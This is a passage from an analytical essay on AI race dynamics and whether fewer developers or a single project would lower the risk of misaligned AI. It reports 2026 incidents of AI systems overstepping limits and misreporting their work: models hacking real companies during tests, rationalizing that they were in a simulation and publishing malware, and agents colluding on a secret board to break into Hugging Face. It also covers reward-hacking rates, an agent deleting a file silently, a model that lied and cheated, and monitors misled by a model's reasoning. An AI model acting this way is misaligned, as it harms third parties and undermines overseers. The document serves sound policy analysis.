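They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that number, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. An invented example shows how racing at an expected loss can be rational. Suppose other firms will build AGI whatever one firm does, with a 20% chance of doom. Doom would cost that firm the equivalent of $1,000 billion, and winning would bring it $100 billion. If it stays out, it expects to lose 0.2 × $1,000 billion = $200 billion. If it joins and has an even chance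 of winning, it still faces that expected loss but adds an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $40 billion. Its expected loss is then $160 billion, which is still terrible but smaller than if it stays out.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the firm's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect". Even sincere fear of a shared catastrophe may therefore not slow anyone down. An account of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about their own products and ask for regulation while spending billions on going faster. The paper proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize so that coming first matters less.

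Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of doom depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. In an industry with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms can spend on safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could backfire. According to the UChicago Harris account, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

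Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances, because private firms respond to a rival that puts safety first by becoming more careful themselves. The public project adds a developer, so safety doesn't depend only on how few developers there are. A private firm could have a similar effect by credibly committing to go slowly. OpenAI once made a related promise, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI, but such a promise slows rivals only if they believe it.

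Two other 2026 papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study how fast developers choose to go, which matters more for the argument about slowing down.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Competition for customers can start a race even if no one fears a rival's AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that want customers. Each can release its technology now, or test it first and perhaps release it in the next period. An early release reveals whether the technology is safe. If it is unsafe, it does damage for one period before the company withdraws it. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market, a share k, when its rival arrives.

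Suppose that one period of testing would reveal any danger. Suppose also that a technology has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that the company's liability would then be ten times the profit a safe product earns from the whole market in one period. Releasing it untested has an expected first-period payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. If the two companies cooperated, they would both wait.

Competition changes the calculation because a head start is valuable. If the two technologies' risks are moderately correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), both are safe with probability 0.855. If the two periods also count equally, the head start is worth 0.855 × (k − 0.5).

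If the first company keeps 70% of the market, the head start is worth about 0.17. That exceeds the expected loss of 0.1, so both companies skip a perfect test and release immediately. At 60% the head start is worth about 0.086, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If both release, they split the market and each bears only half of the loss, 0.05, so a company that expects its rival to release does better by releasing too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". At 55% the head start is worth about 0.043, and both companies wait.

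Similar technologies make the race worse in this case because if one product is safe, the other probably is too. Each company is then more likely to face a competitor in the second period, so it has more to gain from being first.

But similarity can also make companies hesitate. When testing is poor and the risks are highly correlated, a company can learn about its own product's risks from a rival's release. Each may therefore wait for the other to go first, even when releasing both products would increase their combined profits. This waiting may not harm society. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would be bad enough and the two periods count about equally, the best outcome for society is for nobody to release early.

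A very high risk also stops the race here, which seems to contradict Bueno de Mesquita et al.'s *AI Safety and Competition*. The cases differ because a company in that paper is harmed only by its own unsafe product and can avoid that harm by staying out, whereas staying out offers no protection from a catastrophe that hits everyone.

A merger would solve the problem only if the merged company's liability were high enough. In the example above it is, so the company, with no one to beat to market, would wait for the test. Suppose instead that the liability were only five times the profit, that consumers gained twice the profit from a safe product, and that an unsafe one did damage worth a hundred times the profit. A monopolist's expected first-period payoff would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so it would release at once without using even a free and perfect test. For society, the same release would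 be worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 100 = −7.3. The liability would have to be about 33 times the profit to make the monopolist's incentives match society's.

Choi and colleagues therefore recommend setting liability properly before dealing with competition. They would then support open models to weaken first-mover advantages, and give academics more computing power and data so that AI systems become less alike. Where that isn't enough, they suggest direct regulation similar to the EU's AI Act. Most of these measures would spread AI development more widely, which is nearly the opposite of centralizing it.

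### What strong defense changes

None of these models explicitly includes the offense-defense balance, but the balance can affect their payoffs, so the argument from rivalry may still depend on it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state might hate to lose a technology race either because it is already a bitter rival of the winner or because the winner's new technology may threaten its security. States building a slightly better fighter jet are unlikely to cut many corners, they argue, even against a bitter rival, because coming second would do them so little harm. Strong defense makes AI more like the fighter jet, because the winner can't override the loser. International relations theory also supports this. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, notes that technology favoring attack makes arms races more likely, while technology favoring defense may be stabilizing.

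It is less clear that strong defense makes a race less decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues say in a note that m is the advantage of attacking in models of war. In their own model, though, m measures how reliably the better-performing side finishes first. Well-defended power stations limit what the winner can do to the loser afterwards, which is already part of enmity, but they don't change m.

Strong defense also makes disasters less disastrous, and this works in the opposite direction. Enmity in the Armstrong model compares two losses:

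e = (value of winning − value of a rival winning) / (value of winning − value of a disaster)

This is hard to see in the original model, which sets the value of winning at 1 and the value of a disaster at 0. Suppose a team values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 20 and a disaster at 0, so e is 80/100, or 0.8. With five teams, no information and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 75%. If strong defense raises the value of a rival's victory to 70 and nothing else changes, e falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls to 33%. But if defenders can also contain an escaped AI well enough to raise the value of a disaster from 0 to 40, e is 30/60, or 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

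Developers in that last case are more careless because carelessness hurts them less, much as drivers might speed up if their cars became safer. Society is still better off than at the start, because the expected loss from disasters falls from 75 (75% of 100) to 36 (60% of 60). But strong defense prevents far fewer accidents than the fear of losing alone would suggest.

Defense dominance more clearly helps in the race where firms expect to lose by building AGI, because that race depends on a catastrophe that reaches everybody. If defenders could confine the damage to whichever firm caused it, staying out would cost nothing for the firm in the earlier example, which faced a $200 billion expected loss. Joining would bring an expected $40 billion from the prize, but also a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 billion, so the firm would stay out. This part of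 the argument from rivalry therefore needs offense dominance, or at least a kind of harm that defense can't contain, such as the slow handover of decisions to AI.

If strong defense does bring enmity close to zero, the case for partial mergers is even weaker. When each team knows only its own capability, with µ = 1 and e = 0.05, the chance of disaster is about 37% for two teams and 31% for five, so going from five developers to two would slightly increase the risk. Without luck in the race, the risk stays high because the teams' scores bunch together as enmity falls, and even a tiny cut in safety can put a team ahead of many possible rivals. With some luck, as in the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, safety becomes complete as enmity approaches zero. Having one team is still safest in either version, but only because both assume that a team without rivals never cuts safety.

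### The commercial prize

In a world with strong defenses, the main remaining reason for developers to race is money. A hospital with excellent security still has to choose an AI supplier, and it may not want to switch later. Choi and colleagues list several sources of first-mover advantage: user data improves the product, personalized assistants are hard to leave, and a company with better AI can use it to build the next model faster. Companies in their model race even though they can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, a condition that resembles a defense-favoring world.

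How hard developers race depends on how long an early lead lasts. RAND, a policy research organization, describes two views. In one, AGI will spread like earlier technologies, and early advantages will shrink as rivals invest and imitate. In the other, AGI may be different enough for the leader to stay ahead permanently. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives two reasons a company might not much mind losing the race: being first may bring only a small advantage, and a disaster could damage the wider economy the company depends on. The second reason weakens if defenders can contain disasters.

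The argument from rivalry therefore survives in a defense-favoring world, but it is weaker. Premise 2 now rests on market share, prestige and any existing rivalry between countries, rather than on the fear that the winner will rule everyone else. These motives may or may not be enough to make developers take serious risks. Even if they are, a merger is only one remedy. In the example with perfect testing, a rule making both companies wait for the test would also remove the head start.

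Competitors also have to know that defense is strong, or they may still cut safety to win. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US hurried to build its own. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An AI company or government that wrongly believes a rival's victory would be fatal will behave as if e were close to 1, whatever the true balance between offense and defense.

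The models can't establish how large e is, because the modelers choose the value of winning as an input. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the first AI will be transformative. UChicago Harris lists a belief in the enormous value of being first as one of the two assumptions behind *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In *AI Safety and Competition*, the reader can vary the first mover's market share. The models show what follows if winning is very valuable, but finding out whether companies do cut safety under pressure requires evidence.

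Companies may also be wrong that hurrying is in their interest. An essay on the AI Impacts blog compares them to people who play chess as if they were in a tournament when there is none. Acting as if the incentives exist doesn't create them, and if the companies are mistaken, they might be persuaded to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated. If a rival usually catches up within a few months and takes nearly half the market, the companies in the worked example above would wait for the test even without a merger.

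## Whether competition lowers safety in practice

The race models leave out one way that competition could make AI safer. If customers prefer safe products, developers can compete for them by being more careful than their rivals, which is known as a race to the top. Forethought suggests that developers in such a race might look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products.

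Some competing AI companies already share safety work. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic said that such tests work better when organizations share their findings, because no single team can think of every scenario to try. According to the blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic has also shared research on a version of its model Claude that it deliberately made into a reward seeker.

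Building safer products is profitable only if customers want safety and can tell which products have it. But safety is hard to judge; a hospital choosing an AI agent to manage its records can't easily find out how often each one deletes things it shouldn't. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public safety data come from the developers' own evaluations. The startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. The company keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

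Even a well-informed customer may not want every kind of safety. The hospital suffers if an agent deletes its records, but not if the same model helps a stranger design a virus. Gray Swan measures both kinds of risk. In its biological tests, a single attempt to get around the safeguards had a 2.9% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The hospital can look up these numbers, but it has little reason to pay extra for the lower one. A race to the top will therefore tend to produce much less safety for everyone else than for the customer.

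This matters less in a defense-favoring world, but it still matters for loss of control inside a developer, which customers may never see.

### A model of the market for safety

Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety customers would pay for in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the paper's scenario, one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses money through fines or a damaged reputation. The agencies and the provider can all pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer. The provider isn't liable for accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model.

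If the agencies do some of the training themselves, each ends up with a safety level of

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a unit of training, b is how much a lack of training costs, and β is how quickly accidents fall as training increases. A is how much an agency's profit suffers when its costs rise.

Competition makes A larger. An agency with high costs loses customers to its rivals, which hurts the agency but not the industry. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. With five agencies, moderately similar services and β = 1, the formulas give a safety level about 53% higher than the agencies would choose together.

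Adding competitors can also make products less safe, because each new agency takes business from the others and leaves them with less to protect. With the same numbers, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's safety level by about 17%, unless the provider makes up the difference. The provider may do so when it has many customers, because its training benefits all of them at once.

The number of AI developers matters more for centralization than the number of travel agencies. Tsoy suggests in an appendix that having several developers would lower their fees without changing the level of safety, because an alternative developer only helps an agency negotiate a better price. If so, merging the developers would not change how safe the chatbots are.

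The model is a good counterexample to the idea that competition always reduces safety, but it provides little evidence about a race to AGI because it excludes catastrophic risk and its providers gain nothing by finishing first.

### An experiment with two racing players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they do gain by finishing first. It analyzed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs, recruited online. Each person ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and earned more money in that round.

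The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

When the maximum risk of losing everything is 90%, the game can become a severe race to the bottom. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 9 units from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. If both always chose Unsafe, each would stand to earn 68 units but have a 90% chance of losing them all, for an expected payoff of 6.8.

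People in this group still chose Unsafe 56% of the time after the first round, the same rate as with a 60% maximum. With a 10% maximum, the rate was 64%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in one analysis, but only about 1.3 times as high in an analysis planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others. The second result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

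The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a full step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This effect was barely significant when the analysis adjusted for each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). The estimated effect is reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again.

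Everyone in the experiment had one rival, so it can't show whether people would be more careful with no rivals or less careful with several. The risks also fell only on the person who took them. The experiment is modest evidence that people copy a reckless competitor, which is as much a reason for a common rule as for a merger.

### Anthropic's dropped commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). This is roughly what the race models would predict, since a company that pauses alone loses ground.

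Dario Amodei, who is well placed to know as Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make the risks of AI "more acute". But Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the rules Amodei proposes in response would all benefit Anthropic, so he has some interest in making this diagnosis.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic came to doubt that pausing alone would help, or that anyone could define in advance when a pause was necessary. It also didn't stop pausing altogether. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that the company later halted its riskiest reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, because of what the training was teaching its models.

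This case fits the argument from rivalry better than the other recent ones do. But it supports having a single project more strongly than it supports just reducing the number of developers, because a developer that pauses alone may lose too much even if it has only one determined rival.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI did nearly the opposite that September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

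Competition doesn't always make companies release too early. OpenAI shelved a model that was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so it gave something up by not releasing it.

Canceling the model may have done OpenAI little harm, though. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Gray Swan dates the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to November 17, less than seven weeks after the canceled model's earliest possible release date in October. OpenAI also had reason to avoid repeating a recent embarrassment. InternetUA notes that in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

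The decision is also consistent with a race to the top. An agent that deceives its users and ignores their instructions is a bad product, and business customers would probably notice. Shelving a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people would be stronger evidence of caution at OpenAI.

### Differences in cheating

Gray Swan's test of "reward hacking" measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without telling anyone.

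The test has 25 scenarios. These are some of the results from Gray Swan and InternetUA:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

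The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete fiercely with each other. This doesn't fit well with a simple theory that more competition means less safety. But it could fit a version of the rivalry argument in which the leaders have room to be careful and the companies behind them don't. It also fits the view that companies compete to make safer models, since customers don't want agents that cheat. Or OpenAI and Anthropic may just be better at this kind of training.

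The differences between Google's own models are more informative. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google had the same rivals in both cases. Some of that gap may come from differences in the models' size, age or purpose, but the number of competing developers can't explain it.

A different test also gave a different ranking, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Because both the tests and the models differed, neither result should be treated as a lasting measure of how careful each company is.

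### Racing inside a single project

Forethought points out that teams within a merged project could still race each other, though it doesn't say how serious this would be.

If two teams each have a design for the next model, and the director will give most of the computing power to whichever gets good results first, both teams are tempted to skip tests for much the same reason that two companies would be.

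Rival teams within a single project would probably be less tempted than companies to neglect safety. An accident would damage the project that employs both teams, and the losing team would keep its jobs and could work on the winning design. The director could also refuse to count any result until it passed the same safety tests, a condition no chief executive can impose on a competitor.

But the director has to want to impose it. A director whose government fears a foreign rival may care more about the deadline than about safety, and the Manhattan Project kept taking risks even after its rival had clearly lost. Google's results also suggest that teams with the same employer don't necessarily share a safety standard. None of this is direct evidence about teams racing inside an AI developer, and the research seems to lack such evidence.

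### Whether a monopoly would pay for safety

A monopoly has some reason to invest in safety even if nobody forces it to. In Tsoy's main model, the only provider pays for safety training because customers will pay more for a safer AI model.

The provider may not pay for enough training, because it bears the full cost but shares the benefit with its customers. Suppose it charges by subscription and captures half of the benefit, and its customers also do some training of their own. If how useful the provider's training is to them grows with the square root of the amount, the provider buys only about a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's profit.

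Making the provider liable may not help by itself. Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moves existing liability from the customers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and invests the same amount as before. New liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, which gives everyone less reason to invest. A minimum safety standard works more directly, but one that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market.

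These results concern a company that wants to maximize profit. A government project might give more weight to public harm, or it might focus mainly on military strength. Either way, it wouldn't lose customers to a safer competitor. A race to the top needs at least two developers, so a single project would have to replace that pressure with something else.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that having fewer developers would make them safer is weak. Neither the experiment nor any of the company cases compares a field of many developers with a field of few. The best evidence that competition lowers safety concerns the effect of having any rival at all, and merging five developers into two would still leave each with a rival.

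Someone who favors a single project could reply that OpenAI found it easier to shelve a model because it had just released three others, and that it might act differently if it thought the next model would decide who won. This worry is reasonable, and good behavior now doesn't rule it out. But it relies on models of AI races rather than on anything companies have done so far, and strong defense makes it less pressing because coming second would no longer be a disaster.

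## More developers and the total chance of misaligned AI

Even developers who take every precaution could build a misaligned AI by mistake, and more developers mean more chances of a mistake. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would destroy the civilization that drew it. In this argument, each ball is an AI system, and every developer that builds a very capable one draws from the urn.

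Premise 1: Nobody can yet align such a system reliably, so each developer has some chance, p, of building a misaligned one.

Premise 2: Each developer's result is independent of the others'.

Premise 3: p stays the same however many developers there are.

Premise 4: One misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe.

Conclusion: The fewer developers there are, the lower the risk, and a single project is safest.

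Under the first three premises, the arithmetic is the same as for stolen model weights. With n developers, the chance of at least one misaligned system is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 5%. This number and those in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The chance of a misaligned system is then 5% with one developer, about 10% with two, about 23% with five and about 40% with ten.

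This argument applies even if no developer is reckless or overconfident. Five developers could agree completely about which risks are worth taking and still be unlucky. This is different from the problem of one developer releasing a model that the others think is too dangerous.

The formula counts each model separately, though, even when one developer trains several. A single project that trained five very different models in a row, each with an independent 5% chance of misalignment, would face the same 23% chance of at least one misaligned model as five companies that trained one each. Merging the companies reduces the risk only if the merged project builds fewer risky systems, or builds them more carefully.

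### When the chance isn't fixed

Premise 3 is probably false, and relaxing it mostly strengthens the case for a single project. If competition leads developers to neglect safety, p rises with the number of competitors. Five developers, each with a p of 8%, have a 34% chance of producing at least one misaligned system. If a single project could lower its p to 3% by pooling resources, the gap would widen to 31 percentage points.

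A single project could also be worse at alignment than the companies it replaced. A political appointee might run it badly, or it might settle on a poor method that some of the companies would have rejected. Under the other premises, though, it would still be safer than five independent developers with a 5% chance each until its own chance of producing misaligned AI reached about 23%.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralized project should gather evidence early about how hard alignment is, track whether it is likely to solve the problem in time, and stop developing AI if it isn't. A company could do the same, but its rivals might continue.

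### Whether developers fail together

Premise 2 matters more than it may seem. If five developers use the same training methods and those methods have a hidden flaw, their systems may all be misaligned or all be aligned. If failures are completely correlated, the chance of at least one misaligned system is 5%, the same as with one developer. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw and the other half is independent, the chance is about 14%.

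There is good evidence that language models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

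Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, the most capable systems, which matter most here, could be the least independent.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore use other models' mistakes to estimate how often two models would agree by chance. They then test whether they can predict which of 38 models will fail together. To compare two models, they ask both the same open-ended questions and measure how well a compression program shortens their answers together, after adjusting for length and the mix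 of characters. Answers that compress well together share more of their structure.

On all ten sets of test questions, pairs of models whose writing differed more gave the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. When five models voted, groups chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. Differences in meaning alone didn't predict fewer shared mistakes. Someone who wants independent AI systems therefore has to check that the systems differ, not just count the companies that built them.

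Forecasting gives weaker evidence of correlation than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which the paper attributes to overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs. But the models' errors on each question are measured against the same outcome, which can make them correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Two unrelated forecasters who always gave probabilities close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Some of the correlation probably comes from events that nobody could have foreseen.

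None of these tests measures misalignment, and two models can share a false belief about chemistry without sharing a goal. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) addresses misalignment more directly. It tries to predict which kinds of misaligned behavior will appear after developers train a model further on a particular dataset. The choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model or the kind of behavior. Two companies that bought the same bad dataset could therefore end up with similarly misaligned models, even if the models started out quite different.

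### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' computer systems while developers were testing the models' hacking skills. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets inside a closed environment. All three developers had used the same testing company, Irregular, whose environments were accidentally connected to the internet.

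Pardesi, Sultan and Dey of Reuters report that Irregular attributed Meta's incident to the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular confirmed the same security issues also caused Google's incident. Anyone who had treated the three accidents as independent would have badly underestimated the chance of all three happening.

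The models behaved less uniformly once they were online. Gemini got into three companies' systems by guessing passwords or using credentials it found in a public repository, but stopped when it recognized that the companies were real, according to Sabin. Anthropic's models differed among themselves, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes:

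- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package.
- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

The research model's restraint may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the incident from intermediate points, the model usually continued attacking.

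In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had changed its mind. In a longer assessment that also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic found that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also acknowledged that its tests had not warned it of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

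Irregular's mistake let the models onto the internet, but it can't fully explain what they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

The incidents are good evidence that developers share points of failure outside their models, including contractors, but much weaker evidence that different developers will build AIs with the same unintended goals. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models kept trying to complete the exercises they had been given, and the company found no sign of separate goals, concealment or coordination with other agents. The differences between Claude models also suggest that one developer's models can carry somewhat separate risks of misalignment.

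A merger wouldn't have prevented the original mistake, since a single project could also have hired Irregular. Using several testing companies would have made it less likely that one error affected everyone, and developers could do that whether or not they merged.

### What strong defense changes

Premise 4 of the urn argument depends on the balance between attack and defense. One misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe only if nobody can contain it, and in a defense-favoring world somebody usually can.

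Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned system, and the other developers' systems contain such a system 90% of the time. Each developer then has a 0.5% chance of causing an uncontained disaster, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. A single project with the same 5% chance of misalignment, and no peers to contain its system, would have a 5% chance of disaster, about twice as high.

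Whether having more developers is safer depends on how reliably they contain each other's misaligned systems. For n developers to be safer than one, they have to contain roughly 1 − 1/n of those systems, which is about half with two developers, 80% with five, and 90% with ten.

This comparison is a little unfair to the single project, because power companies, banks and governments would still defend themselves against its system. If they could contain it half the time without help from another frontier developer, the single project's risk would also be 2.5%. The comparison therefore depends on how much protection rival developers add to everyone else's defenses.

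More developers could add a great deal to the defense against misaligned AI. Defense is favored only if defenders have AI comparable to the attacker's, and with one frontier developer, all of that AI comes from a single source. If the developer's latest model is misaligned, defenders may have to fight it with copies of itself or with older models. Rival developers would at least give them another source of comparable AI.

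Rivals are also useful if a misaligned AI never escapes. If one of five companies gradually loses control of its research to such a system, the other four can continue their own research without that system and perhaps help investigate. If a single project loses control in this way, there may be no outside group with the people and models needed to understand what went wrong.

Several writers therefore object to having a single point of failure. Beren (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that if one AI dominates the world, its makers have to align it on the first attempt. This objection is weaker against a single project, which doesn't have to build a dominant AI and probably couldn't in a defense-favoring world. The project can also test and discard many models before relying on one. But if it misses a fault in that model, nobody else has a comparable system without the fault.

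Strong defense reverses the effect of correlation. If nobody can contain a misaligned system, correlated failure makes several developers safer, because they will at least tend to fail on the same occasion. If peers can usually contain it, correlated failure makes several developers more dangerous, because the peers may be misaligned as well. This table assumes that p is 5% and that nobody can contain a fault that all five systems share:

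| How much of each developer's risk comes from a shared fault | Five developers, no containment | Five developers, peers contain 90% of separate faults | Single project, no containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Half | 14% | 3.7% | 5% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

On these numbers, five developers with good containment are never more dangerous than one, but they are no safer if their faults are completely shared. Competition could change this result by raising p. If p rose to 12%, five developers with independent faults and 90% containment would face a 5.9% risk, slightly more than a single project would face if its p stayed at 5%.

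Contained failures also do some harm. With five independent developers, there is a 23% chance that at least one system is misaligned, and defenders would have to deal with it. People who expect misaligned systems to appear may reasonably accept more small emergencies in return for a lower chance of an uncontrollable one, but the small ones could still be expensive and frightening.

### When containment fails

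When different developers' AIs share faults, the systems meant to catch those faults can have them too. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. Monitors could similarly miss a misaligned AI's bad behavior if they shared its blind spots.

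A model's reasoning may also mislead the monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them, too, to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

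Containment could also fail because AI systems cooperate with one another instead of opposing the misaligned one. OpenAI had intended the agents that broke into Hugging Face to work independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents taking the test found each other on a secret message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there and organized themselves into a hierarchy, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

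These agents all came from one developer, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI's models would cooperate with Google's. They may be better evidence against relying on a single developer, since many copies of the same model could cooperate more easily than models trained separately by different companies. But different companies' models can communicate too, and 90% containment would be far too optimistic if they did so to evade people.

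The third problem is that a misaligned system could be far ahead of its rivals, as in the earlier dispute about a six-month lag. If one developer's AI starts improving itself much faster than the others', four weaker competitors may not help.

Even ordinary containment was patchy in the 2026 incidents. The automated security systems of PyPI, a public library of Python software, removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, and the model had used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. The incidents that Anthropic first disclosed affected three organizations, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything wrong. This is evidence about today's defenses, which are probably much weaker than those of a defense-favoring world.

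### One success could help everyone

The urn argument assumes that one failure can ruin things for everyone. It leaves out the possibility that a developer could learn how to align very capable systems and save everyone by showing the other developers how.

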